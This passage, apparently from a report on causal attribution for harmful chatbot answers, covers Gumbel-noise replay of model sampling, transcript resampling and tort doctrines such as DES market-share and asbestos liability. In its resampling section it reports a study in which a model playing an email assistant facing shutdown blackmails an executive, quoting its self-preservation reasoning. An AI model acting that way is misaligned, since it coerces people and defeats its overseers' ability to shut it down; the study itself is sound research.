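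3. **Make the change.** Swap in the other model, or edit the prompt or part of the answer.
4. **Rerun with the old noise.** At each position, compute the new probabilities from the new text so far, add the old noise for that position, and take the token with the highest total.

The noise in step 1 has to follow the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. The formula $u = -\ln(-\ln V)$ generates this noise when $V$ is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. Each token is then chosen with exactly its own probability, because the method is equivalent to a race. Each token gets a waiting time $E/p$, where $p$ is its probability and $E$ is a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the token with the shortest wait wins. A token with probability 0.003 waits 333 units on average and one with probability 0.997 waits about 1 unit, so the rare token wins 3 races in 1,000.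 Taking logarithms turns this race into the formula in step 1.

Step 2 depends on what the provider kept. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes only a few integers to store, and regenerate the noise from it. They note that reusing the seed is not enough if the edited text has a different number of tokens, because each position would then get noise that belonged to another position.

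If there is no such record, Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from the text. They first draw a total (score plus noise) for the chosen token, then draw totals for all the other tokens on the condition that none exceeds it. Subtracting the model's scores leaves one set of noise values that would have produced the text. Many other sets would have produced the same text, so an investigator should repeat the procedure and count how often the harm recurs.

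In the yes-or-no version of the example, replays with inferred noise give a safe dose two times out of three. If the value of $U$ was saved, the replay has a definite result. The more careful version would have given a safe dose if $U$ was 0.0021, but not if it was 0.0008. Under this coupling, the two-thirds measures the investigator's uncertainty about the draw.

### Why Gumbel noise?

As the example with answers A and B showed, laying tokens along a line makes the result depend on their order. The Gumbel-max method avoids this because each token has its own noise. It also has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. With the same noise, the changed model can switch to another token only if that token's probability has risen relative to the original token's. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the original model samples token A, with probability 0.6, over token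 B, with probability 0.4. If a change to the text raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the replay must produce A again. Sampling with fresh noise would produce B 30% of the time, even though the change made B less likely.

With only two outcomes, stability leads to the same-number coupling, and the Gumbel-max method gives the hospital's patient a probability of necessity of exactly 2/3. With three or more outcomes, this probability can also depend on details unrelated to harm. Suppose the model has three possible answers: a dangerous dose, the right dose written as "5 mg", and the right dose written as "5 milligrams".

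| Answer | Less careful version | More careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| "5 mg" | 89.7% | 10.0% |
| "5 milligrams" | 10.0% | 89.9% |

Both versions give the dangerous dose on the same noise only if that dose wins the race in both. The chance of this is 1 divided by a sum with one term per answer. Each term is the answer's probability divided by that of the dangerous dose, taken from whichever version makes this ratio larger. Here the sum is $1 + 299 + 899$, so the chance is about 0.083%, and the probability of necessity is $1 - 0.083/0.3$, or about 72%. The harm rates have not changed, but the probability of necessity has risen from 67% because the more careful version prefers a different spelling.

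Ravfogel and colleagues concede that other kinds of noise could give different results. Their main argument for Gumbel noise comes from a 1927 theory of human choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise and a person picks the option with the highest total. When there are more than two options and all have the same kind of noise, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. They describe this as an appeal to precedent. It is a good reason for researchers to settle on one convention, but not evidence about what a particular model would have written. Stability does not single out the Gumbel-max method either, since later work has found other methods that satisfy it. Chatzi and colleagues cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal's argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

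### What replays of real models look like

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, write a short story about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island, touches its treasure and loses everything. They then changed the name in the first sentence to Maeve and generated the story again. With fresh random numbers, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original random numbers, it followed the original for several sentences, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return and the story ended happily. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words.

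They repeated this with 2,000 questions from real chat logs and two models, changing one word in each answer and regenerating the rest. On average, the text stayed closer to the original with the old noise than with fresh noise. This was also true, though less so than with Gumbel noise, for a sampler that lays tokens along a line. These results confirm that the method behaves as designed, but they can't confirm that the replay is what "would have" happened, for the reason that applies to all couplings. The guarantee of stability also no longer holds in general if the provider uses top-p sampling, although the replays in these tests still stayed closer to the originals.

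Ravfogel and colleagues came closer to the hospital's question, since they replaced one model with another. In one experiment, they edited the older model GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They collected 75 sentences in which the unedited model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris, inferred the random numbers behind each, and ran the edited model with the same numbers. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the replays and still in Paris in the rest. If "Paris" were the harmful output and the edit were a safety measure, these figures would suggest that the edit would have prevented a little over half of the harms.

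The replays changed in other ways too. In one sentence, the museum was founded in Paris in 1308 by a Bernard le Gendre, and in the replay it was founded in Rome in 1108 by a pope. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a base version of Llama 3 with one trained to follow instructions. The base version had wrongly described an academic as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the replay wrongly described him as a politician. A more careful medical assistant could also replace one dangerous dose with another, so an investigator has to check that the replayed answer is safe, not just different.

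### The same token with another meaning

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that reusing the same random numbers can favour the same token even when its meaning has changed. In its example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If the model had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely because the model chose it the first time, so hiding from the bear counts as evidence that the model would have faced the lion. The same problem can occur with doses. If the original answer was "500 mg" and the replayed answer has just said that it will give doses in micrograms, the old noise still makes "500" more likely, although that is now a thousandth of the original dose.

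Their alternative classifies each output by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, carries that meaning over to the imagined run, and picks an output that fits it. The method needs only samples from the model, not its probabilities or noise. In one test, they altered GPT2-XL to write biographies of women instead of men and checked whether the person's profession changed. It changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with token-level replay. In a test on Reddit comments, they changed a word in the prompt, and the main emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with token-level replay.

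The objection is sound, but these results don't show that the new method gives truer answers, because the method is designed to preserve the profession and the test measures whether it does. If the model associates some professions with men, changing the person's gender affects the profession, and a method that keeps the profession constant will hide this. In a case about harm, carrying over the meaning "dangerous dose" would make harm more likely in the imagined run. Coupling meanings instead of tokens may be the right assumption, but more sampling can't test it either.

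The idea is still useful for the patient's case. If the only question is whether the dose was dangerous, "5 mg" and "5 milligrams" should count as one outcome. Grouping them this way and using the same-number coupling brings the probability of necessity back from 72% to 67%. An investigator can then calculate it from the two harm rates alone, without replaying any tokens.

### When the original answer does not come back

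An investigator who wants to use saved random numbers should first rerun the original, unchanged model with them to see whether the dangerous answer reappears. It may not, because the rounding in a model's calculations depends on how many requests the server is handling together, as Thinking Machines showed. Exactly the same set of requests gives the same results, but one patient's log doesn't include the other people's requests, so it doesn't fully describe the run. The hardware and the software version can also affect the rounding.

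Rounding can change a token when two candidates are nearly tied. This is rare at any one position but more likely to happen somewhere in a long answer. If the less careful version doesn't reproduce its dangerous answer when rerun with the same random numbers, then a safe answer from the more careful version with those numbers is weak evidence that the training mattered.

Providers can prevent these differences in rounding by fixing the order of the calculations, which slows the server. In the Thinking Machines test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs with standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The fix has to be running before the harm occurs, because the original rounding can't be recovered afterwards. At temperature zero, a provider with the fix doesn't need coupling, because there is no random draw. Each version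 has exactly one answer to the prompt, so a single run of the more careful version shows what it would have given the patient.

### Resampling from inside a transcript

An investigator can also leave the model unchanged and test which part of an answer led to the harm. They keep the text up to some point, let the model continue many times with fresh random numbers, and record how often the harm follows. Repeating this from a later point shows how much the text in between changed the harm rate. This avoids the problem of coupling because it compares rates, which doesn't require knowing how one particular draw would have gone.

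In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied this to reasoning models, which write out their working before they act. They adapted a scenario from an earlier study by Anthropic researchers. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional firm. It learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 p.m., that only Kyle can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. In some runs, the model ends up threatening to expose him.

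The researchers collected 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. For each sentence of the reasoning, they went back to the point just before it and generated 100 new continuations. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They then measured a sentence's effect by comparing the outcomes with and without it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

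$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Here $P_k$ is the share of outcomes in category $k$ without the sentence, and $Q_k$ is the share with it. The divergence is zero if the sentence doesn't change these shares.

By this measure, all kinds of sentences initially seemed about equally important. One reason is that a model often returns to an idea a few sentences after the researchers remove it. So they removed the idea again each time it returned, and they call the number of rounds this took resilience. They then recalculated each sentence's effect using only continuations in which its idea never returned.

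Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had very little effect. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind of sentence, and their divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two roughly equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle and threatening to reveal the affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the blackmail came from noticing the leverage and forming a plan, and that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisation.

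They don't regard this as proof that self-preservation played no part, since a model's internal processing may not match what it writes. Another reason for caution is that removing a sentence about survival doesn't change the prompt, which tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, or the emails, which announce the wipe. To find out whether the threat of being wiped caused the blackmail, one would have to change the emails.

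The refined measure has its own weakness, because it selects continuations by what happens later in them, and those in which the model never returns to an idea may be unusual in other ways. A second test avoids this selection and supports the finding. When the researchers inserted sentences about self-preservation at various points, the blackmail rate hardly changed.

They also tried inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as "But is that ethical?" Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other transcripts had little effect. When they let the model generate many next sentences and picked one that expressed the same kind of doubt, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. In the blackmail tests, the model carried on as if nothing had been inserted 24.5% of the time with handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% with sentences it had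 generated itself. An investigator who edits a transcript by hand may therefore wrongly conclude that a step in the reasoning made no difference.

For a rare harm, the method works best from a point close to the error. Suppose the harm rate is 0.3% at the start of the hospital's prompt, still 0.3% after the assistant's opening sentences, 60% after it has converted the patient's weight wrongly, and 100% once it has written the dose. A hundred continuations from the start would include no dangerous dose about 74% of the time. A hundred from each of two points, just before and just after the conversion, are enough to show that the conversion accounts for most of the rise in the harm rate. The investigator can also have the more careful version continue from the same two points. If it rarely makes the wrong conversion but gives a dangerous dose just as often when the wrong weight is already in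 the text, the extra training helped by preventing that error, not by catching it.

A jump in the harm rate is better evidence of what caused the harm than the rate alone. Macar and colleagues also studied a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", the answer was no 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Similarly, the sentence that states a dangerous dose may only reflect an earlier error.

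Sometimes the harm rate rises gradually instead of jumping. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and picked 40 cases in which it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied more and more of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered. Across all the answers, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. If a misleading remark in a patient's question worked like this, the harm rate would rise slowly through the answer, and the investigator would have to remove the remark from the prompt to see its effect.

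## The drug DES and liability by market share

Replaying an answer requires knowing which model produced it, and sometimes nobody does. A patient may remember a chatbot's advice but not which chatbot gave it, and a harmful picture can circulate for years without a record of the program that made it. American courts faced a similar problem when women had good evidence that the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) had injured them but could not show which company had made the pills. Some courts responded with market-share liability, which divides damages among the makers according to their share of sales.

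### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent a miscarriage. The drug can cause cancer in daughters exposed to it before birth, and the disease takes at least 10 or 12 years to appear. Surgeons had removed a malignant bladder tumour from Sindell, and she needed constant monitoring for precancerous growths. The case reached the court before any trial, so the judges took her allegations as true, including the claim that the makers should have known of the danger.

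About 200 companies had made DES, all from the same formula. Pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock, and the makers kept no records of who took their pills. Sindell admitted she could not identify which company had made her mother's pills, and the trial court dismissed her case.

Her main precedent was *Summers v. Tice*, a California decision from 1948. Two hunters had negligently fired in the plaintiff's direction, and a shot hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable for all of the damages and left it to each "to absolve himself if he can". Otherwise both might have escaped liability, even though both had been negligent and one had hit him.

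In *Summers*, everyone who could have fired the shot was in court. Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, so the one that supplied her mother might not have been among them. The court also rejected the idea that the whole industry had acted together. The makers had relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing, but this is common in most industries and doesn't amount to an agreement to do wrong. Chatbot providers that borrow each other's safety tests presumably wouldn't count as acting together either.

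The court then voted four to three to adapt the *Summers* rule by measuring each company's share of sales instead of counting companies. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90% of the DES on the market. If so, there was only a 10% chance that the real supplier was not among them. The court held that a plaintiff who sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug could shift the burden of proof to them. Each would pay a fraction of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES after Sindell was born.

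The majority reasoned that a company with 20% of sales supplied the pills in roughly a fifth of all cases. If it pays 20% of the damages in every case, it pays about as much in total as if it had paid in full for the injuries its own pills caused. The majority also thought that negligent makers should bear the cost of the uncertainty before an innocent plaintiff did, especially since they had helped to make the proof unavailable by selling a drug with such delayed effects.

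Justice Richardson, dissenting, pointed out that the makers could no more disprove causation than Sindell could prove it, so whichever side bore the burden of proof would lose on that issue. A company might have to pay even though it probably played no part in her injury. He also thought the rule treated her better than ordinary victims, who can sue only the person who injured them and get nothing if that person has no money. He feared that the rule would discourage new medicines, and wanted the legislature to decide.

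Richardson's objection about individual cases seems right. The averages address a different complaint, that a company would pay for more harm than it had done, and only if the company faces many such cases and the courts measure its share correctly. The majority also didn't define a substantial share. In 1985, the Supreme Court of California held that a single maker with 10% of national sales did not have one.

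### A maker that can prove its innocence

The New York Court of Appeals' *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989) involved many more plaintiffs, with nearly 500 DES cases pending in the state. The court based liability on market share but required national shares. In California, the parties had spent years trying to work out shares for smaller areas before settling on national figures.

A company with 20% of national sales might have sold very little in New York, so its payments there would not match the injuries it had caused in the state. The court accepted this mismatch and justified the payments differently. Each company would pay for the risk it had created for the public at large, whether or not it had caused the particular injury.

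In New York, a company therefore could not escape liability by proving that its pills had never reached the plaintiff's mother. Suppose she remembered taking a round white tablet, and one company had sold only red capsules. That company would pay nothing in California, but it would still pay its full national share in New York, because the colour of its product was a matter of luck and did not make it less blameworthy. Only a company that had never sold DES for use in pregnancy could avoid paying. Judge Mollen, who dissented on this point, noted that no other state with a similar rule had refused to let makers prove that they had not supplied the pills. The majority conceded that its approach lacked a logical link between liability and causation in a single case.

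Similarly, if a chatbot provider's complete records showed that its system had never produced a harmful text, the provider would not be liable under *Sindell* but would still have to pay under New York's rule in *Hymowitz*. That rule may be a reasonable way to fund compensation, but it does not help identify which system caused an injury.

California and New York agree that each company owes only its own share. If some makers have closed or are missing from the case, the plaintiff recovers less than her full damages.

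### Why the pills had to be interchangeable

Sales are a good guide to who caused an injury only if every maker's product is equally dangerous. Suppose maker $i$ sold a share $s_i$ of all the pills, and a fraction $r_i$ of its pills caused an injury. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a particular injury came from maker $i$ is

$$P(i \mid \text{injury}) = \frac{s_i r_i}{\sum_j s_j r_j}$$

If $r$ is the same for every maker, it cancels out and leaves $s_i$, the market share. This was a fair assumption because all DES had the same chemical composition, which is also why nobody could tell the pills apart a generation later.

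Few other products are so uniform, which is one reason many courts have refused to extend the rule. In 1997, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected it for lead paint, partly because the body absorbs more lead from some pigments than from others. In 2001, New York's highest court rejected it for handguns, reasoning that guns are not identical, that investigators can often identify a gun's maker, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that all the makers marketed their guns in the same way. The court had already called DES "a singular case" in *Hymowitz*. Courts in Missouri and Iowa did not let even DES plaintiffs recover damages if they could not name the maker, and the Iowa court said that any change to that requirement should come from the legislature.

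Answers from different chatbots are interchangeable only in that two models can write the same dangerous sentence, and a reader may be unable to tell which one wrote it. The models have different training and safeguards, so their harm rates can differ widely, as they did in the insulin test by Healey and colleagues. Dividing liability by market share would treat all the models as equally dangerous.

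Wisconsin's version of the rule could take account of this. In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), the state's supreme court made each DES company liable in proportion to the risk it had created for the plaintiff, with market share as one piece of evidence. The New York Court of Appeals called this the most refined approach but did not adopt it because, with hundreds of cases pending, it did not want an open-ended assessment of scores of companies in each one.

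### A picture that three generators might have made

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), an English High Court judge had to decide whether to attribute an AI output of unknown origin to Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Getty Images, a photo agency, complained that Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with Getty watermarks. One of its exhibits was a watermarked picture of a woman among other women, created on 28 August 2022. The user who posted it to Getty had referred only to "AI systems like Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney".

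In paragraph 165 of the judgment, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith declined to infer that Stable Diffusion had made the picture. Any of the three generators might have made it, and Stability was not responsible for the other two. The watermark didn't help, because it pointed to the photographs a generator had learned from, not to the generator. She was more willing to draw an inference about four pictures made with Stable Diffusion a day earlier. She could not tell which early version had produced them, but she used the date to narrow it down to versions 1.1 to 1.4.

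Getty wanted to use the picture as evidence of how Stable Diffusion behaves, but it is weak evidence because it may well have come from a competitor. Nobody asked the judge to divide liability for the picture into shares. To estimate the probability that each generator made it, a court would need to know how many pictures each was producing in August 2022 and how often each added a Getty watermark.

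### Weighting the shares by harm rate

Suppose a patient is injured after following a dangerous answer from a chatbot. The patient kept a copy of the text but doesn't know which of three providers' chatbots wrote it. The table gives invented figures for questions like the patient's.

| Provider | Share of all answers | Harm rate per 10,000 answers | Harmful answers per million from all three | Share of harmful answers |
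|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 60 | 15% |
| B | 30% | 5 | 150 | 37% |
| C | 10% | 20 | 200 | 49% |

The last column sums to 101% because of rounding. Provider A gives most of the answers but is the least likely source of a harmful one, while Provider C gives only a tenth of the answers but almost half of the harmful ones.

Suppose each of these 410 harmful answers leads to a $1 million loss. If a court divided the losses by share of answers, A would pay $246 million for $60 million of harm, and C would pay $41 million for $200 million of harm. C would have little reason to make its model safer, because its competitors would pay for most of the harm its model caused. If the court instead weighted the shares by harm rate, each provider would pay, on average, for the harm its own model caused, which was the aim of *Sindell*.

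A minimum market share could also produce the wrong result. After weighting, C is the most likely source of the injury, but with only 10% of the answers, C alone would not have a substantial share of the market under the 1985 decision.

In an ordinary lawsuit, the patient has to show that C was more likely than not the source of the answer. C's probability is just under 50%, so even C would probably win. If A proved that it had not produced the answer, C's probability would rise to 200 out of 350, or 57%, and the patient could identify C as the source by the ordinary standard. Evidence that clears one provider can therefore make another liable.

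### What the calculation needs

For this calculation, the court would need to know how many questions of the relevant kind each provider answered during the period when the patient could have asked. Overall market share is not enough, because a company with 60% of all chatbot traffic might answer only 10% of questions about drug doses. The court would also need a harm rate for each chatbot version in service at the time, measured with realistic prompts and the settings patients had. Some of those versions may no longer be available to test.

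Low harm rates are hard to measure precisely. If A's model gave 10 harmful answers in 100,000 test runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000. Even if everything else in the table were known exactly, A's share of the harm would then be between 8% and 24%.

Washington's supreme court put the burden of proving shares on the companies. It presumed that all the DES makers in a case had equal shares, and let each one prove that its own was smaller. If some succeeded, the shares of those that could not went up. Under this rule, the three chatbot providers would each start at a third. If A proved that its share was 15%, B and C would go up to about 43% each. This would give providers a reason to disclose their figures, but A could not calculate its weighted share without knowing how many answers B and C gave and their harm rates.

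Unlike a DES pill, a text can offer evidence of which model produced it. An investigator who has the patient's prompt and access to all three models can use their token probabilities to calculate how likely each was to write this exact answer. That probability replaces the harm rate in the formula. Suppose B was four times as likely as C to write these words, and A would almost never have written them. B's weight is $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ and C's is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, so the probability that B wrote the answer is about 92%. With evidence that strong, the patient could sue B alone.

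### Records that would identify the source

Good records would make all of this unnecessary. A provider that keeps its outputs can search them for the patient's text. A match would usually identify the source, and a complete log without a match would rule the provider out. Provenance marks also help identify the source, but they are attached to the output or embedded in it. A generator can attach a signed label to an image file, or add a hidden pattern to an image's pixels or a text's choice of words.

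A screenshot drops the label, and editing can weaken a hidden pattern. A missing mark proves little if some generators never add one. People can also run open models on their own computers, so no provider has a log or even a count of the answers.

A provider whose model did the harm may also be better off without records. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep records, including logs of model behaviour, for at least six years after release. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could draw an inference against it, but only on factors that bear on whether the model was defective. The court could not use that clause to presume that the developer's model produced an unattributed answer.

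### Recent proposals for sharing liability

Most recent proposals for sharing AI liability assume the model is known and divide responsibility among the companies and people behind it. Under the Future of Life Institute bill, the developer, distributor and deployer of a defective model would be jointly and severally liable if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. An injured person could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company could then recover part of it from the others. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes joint and several liability for negligent deployers and users of generative AI, because jurors may shift blame from the AI system to its user, which can reduce what the victim receives.

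*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) discusses a harm that involves one company's training data, a second company's base model, a third's fine-tuning and a fourth's product. It proposes dividing responsibility by how far each party's intentions shaped the harmful output, but warns against treating the shares as exact probabilities, since each decision in the chain affects the later ones. That objection has less force against the calculation for A, B and C, because only one of the three models wrote the answer, so their probabilities have to add up to 100%.

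The paper also suggests compensation funds as a model. The United States taxes every dose of vaccine to pay for injuries, and about 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay a patient who cannot identify the chatbot. But a flat tax on chatbot answers would divide the cost by unweighted market share, with A paying 60% and C paying 10%. To avoid this, the tax would have to be higher for models with higher harm rates.

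Oxford Law Blogs (2025) comes closer to making competitors pay for each other's harms. It proposes shared liability among the leading AI firms to address disasters so costly that the firm responsible could not pay for them. Since a firm's liability is limited in practice to what it can afford, it has too little reason to take further precautions. In *Sindell*, the problem was instead that nobody could identify the maker.

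### A known source and an unproven fault

Market-share liability can help when nobody knows which system produced an output, but it can't show whether a fault in a known system caused the harm. If only one provider's model could have produced the output, that provider's share is 100%, however carefully it trained the model.

The two questions were easier to confuse in the DES cases because the makers were accused of selling the drug for use in pregnancy without proper tests and warnings. If a court knew which company had made the pills, it could reasonably suppose that the mother would not have taken them if the company had behaved properly. A chatbot case is different because a carefully trained model might have given the same dangerous answer.

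Suppose we know from a log that the patient's answer came from C, which raises the probability that C was the source from 49% to 100%. Suppose also that better training would have cut C's harm rate from 20 to 15 per 10,000. Three-quarters of C's harmful answers would then be expected even with better training. If the same random numbers are used for both versions, the probability that the poor training was necessary for this injury is only 25%, and the log does not change that figure.

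The rule also assumes that every company that has to pay was at fault. In *Summers*, the court shifted the burden of proof because both hunters had been negligent. Provider A, with one harmful answer in 10,000, may have taken every reasonable precaution, and if so, there is no good reason to make it pay 15% of the damages. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes making fault easier to prove. A jury could decide whether a company had been careless, without further evidence of carelessness, if its model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance or behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong. A patient who won on that point would still have to show that the carelessness caused the dangerous answer.

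## Asbestos, Bendectin and late diagnosis: liability for increasing a risk

Suppose a log shows which model gave a patient a dangerous answer, and a court accepts that the developer was careless. The patient can prove that the carelessness made a dangerous answer more likely, but not that it caused this one. People with asbestos cancers, birth defects and late diagnoses have sued with the same gap in their evidence. They may recover full damages, a share or nothing, depending on the court and the injury.

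### Brick dust and asbestos fibres

In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a worker developed dermatitis from brick dust. His employer, the Coal Board, was not to blame for the dust that got on his skin in the kilns, but it should have provided showers. Without them, he cycled home still covered in dust. Doctors could say that longer contact with the dust made dermatitis more likely, but not whether washing at work would have prevented his. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the Board liable anyway. One of the judges, Lord Salmon, thought that the difference between raising the risk of a disease and helping to cause it might interest "students of philosophy" but was "far too unreal to be recognised by the common law". Lord Rodger quoted the remark in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), a later House of Lords case on the same problem.

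With a stochastic model, raising the risk of an injury is different from being necessary for it. In the earlier example with harm rates of 1.01 and 1 per 1,000, careless training raises every patient's risk, but under the same-number coupling it is necessary for only about 1% of the injuries.

Thirty years after *McGhee*, the House of Lords decided *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), which concerned three men who had worked with asbestos in several places and developed mesothelioma. Asbestos dust can cause this usually fatal cancer decades after a person inhales it. One of the men, Mr Matthews, had handled asbestos-lined scrap in the 1960s for a firm that he could no longer sue. In 1973 he spent five or six weeks making asbestos pipes for a second company, and he later worked for four years around lagged pipes at a third company's factory. The second and third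 companies admitted that they had exposed him unlawfully. On the medical evidence, a single fibre had probably started the cancer, and nobody could tell which firm's asbestos it came from. Under the but-for test he would have lost against each company, because he could not show that he would probably have stayed well without that company's dust.

The court held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk of mesothelioma. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might then have to pay for a disease it had not caused, but he thought it worse to leave the victim without compensation. He also thought the ordinary test created a perverse incentive, because an employer could avoid every mesothelioma claim by hiring only people who had already inhaled large amounts of asbestos elsewhere.

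### Paying for a share of the risk

*Fairchild* did not decide how much each employer should pay. Mr Barker's estate brought the next case. He had inhaled asbestos while working for two companies and again as a self-employed plasterer, when he had failed to protect himself. One of the companies was insolvent. The trial judge made the other, Corus, pay full damages, less 20% for Mr Barker's own carelessness.

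By four votes to one, the House of Lords decided that Corus owed only its share of the damages. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that *Fairchild* had made employers liable for creating a risk, so the risk was the damage they had done. Although a death can't be divided, "chances are infinitely divisible", just as buying more raffle tickets gives a person a larger chance of winning. He suggested dividing the damages by length of exposure, with allowance for its intensity and the type of asbestos. He also argued that a defendant who only may have caused a harm has a reason to pay less, unlike one who definitely caused it along with others. He found a precedent in the American decisions on DES, which divide liability by market share.

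Lord Rodger dissented. He pointed out that the claimants in the earlier cases had sued for a disease, not for a risk. He recalled an earlier judge's scorn for the idea that when two dogs kill a sheep, each has half killed it. He also objected to the practical result. Two insolvent companies accounted for about 83% of the time that another of the men, Mr Patterson, had spent around asbestos, so shares based on time would leave his family with 17% of the damages, although every exposure had been unlawful.

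Within three months, Parliament adopted Lord Rodger's position, but only for mesothelioma. The UK Supreme Court describes section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 as making everyone who wrongly exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos dust jointly and severally liable for the full damages. Courts still divide the damages for other diseases, as in the 2016 lung cancer case *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks*.

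### An 18% increase

The most extreme application was the Court of Appeal case *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd* (2009), about Enid Costello, who had died of mesothelioma. Her employer, Greif, had exposed her to some asbestos, and the rest of her risk came from the small amount in the air that everyone breathes. Greif argued that it should not be liable because it had raised her risk by only 18% above the background level from that air.

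For every 100 cases of the disease in the general population, there would be 118 among the same number of people with her exposure. The 18 extra cases are about 15% of the 118, so on that arithmetic there was a 15% chance that she would not have developed the disease without Greif's dust. The Supreme Court, which had by then replaced the House of Lords, still unanimously held the company liable in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd; Knowsley Metropolitan Borough Council v Willmore* (2011). It decided that a claimant need not show that the employer had doubled the risk. As UKSC Blog explains, the seven judges extended the *Fairchild* exception to cases with a single wrongdoer and a background risk that was nobody's fault. Because of the 2006 Act, Greif had to pay in full.

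Lady Hale began her judgment with the words "I pity the practitioners as well as the academics", according to Solicitors Journal's *Game of chance*.

Greif's position is close to that of the developer in the hospital example, because in both cases one party was at fault and some risk would have remained even if it had behaved perfectly. If a court treated careless training like asbestos exposure, the developer with harm rates of 3 and 1 per 1,000 would pay full damages, and so might the developer with rates of 1.01 and 1. *Barker* cites an older rule that any more than trivial contribution counts as material, but no court has said whether a 1% increase in risk is trivial.

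### Where the exception stops

The judges who made this exception worried that it would apply so widely that it replaced the rule. Their main safeguard comes from *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), in which a premature baby received too much oxygen because of a junior doctor's mistake. The baby went blind. Excess oxygen can cause that kind of blindness, but so can four other conditions that the baby had, and his claim failed because nobody could say which had caused it.

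In *Fairchild*, Lord Hoffmann had doubted that this distinction was principled, giving the example of a man who had inhaled two different dusts, either of which could have caused the same cancer. Four years later, in *Barker*, he wrote that he had been wrong, and that the exception applies only if the other possible cause worked by the same mechanism. Two slightly different dusts might meet that test, but asbestos and cigarettes would not, so a smoker with lung cancer can't use the exception to resolve whether asbestos or smoking caused it.

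The exception also requires an actual disease, so a healthy worker who has inhaled asbestos can't sue for the risk alone. In Lord Rodger's formulation, the claimant must have proved everything that it was possible to prove, so that only the limits of science prevent proof of causation. The competing exposure can be wrongful, natural or the victim's own doing.

The hospital patient's case meets the requirement of a single mechanism if the only doubt is whether a more careful version of the model would also have given the dangerous dose, because the mechanism is a wrong number in an answer either way. But if the patient's kidneys failed and the underlying illness could have caused that without an overdose, the case looks like *Wilsher*. The patient would first have to prove by the ordinary standard that the dose caused the failure.

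### The rule that the risk must more than double

American courts were stricter with plaintiffs in cases over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with malformed limbs after their mothers had taken it. In their case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges in 1993 to check the reliability of scientific evidence. It sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which ruled against the families in 1995.

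Under California law, the families had to prove that Bendectin was more likely than not the cause of the defects. Let $p_1$ be the rate of such defects among children whose mothers took the drug and $p_0$ the rate among other children. If the drug accounts for the extra cases and no others, the probability that it caused a particular child's defect is the share of cases that are extra. The families would then need

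$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1} > \frac{1}{2}$$

Multiplying both sides by $2p_1$ gives $2p_1 - 2p_0 > p_1$, which simplifies to

$$p_1 > 2p_0$$

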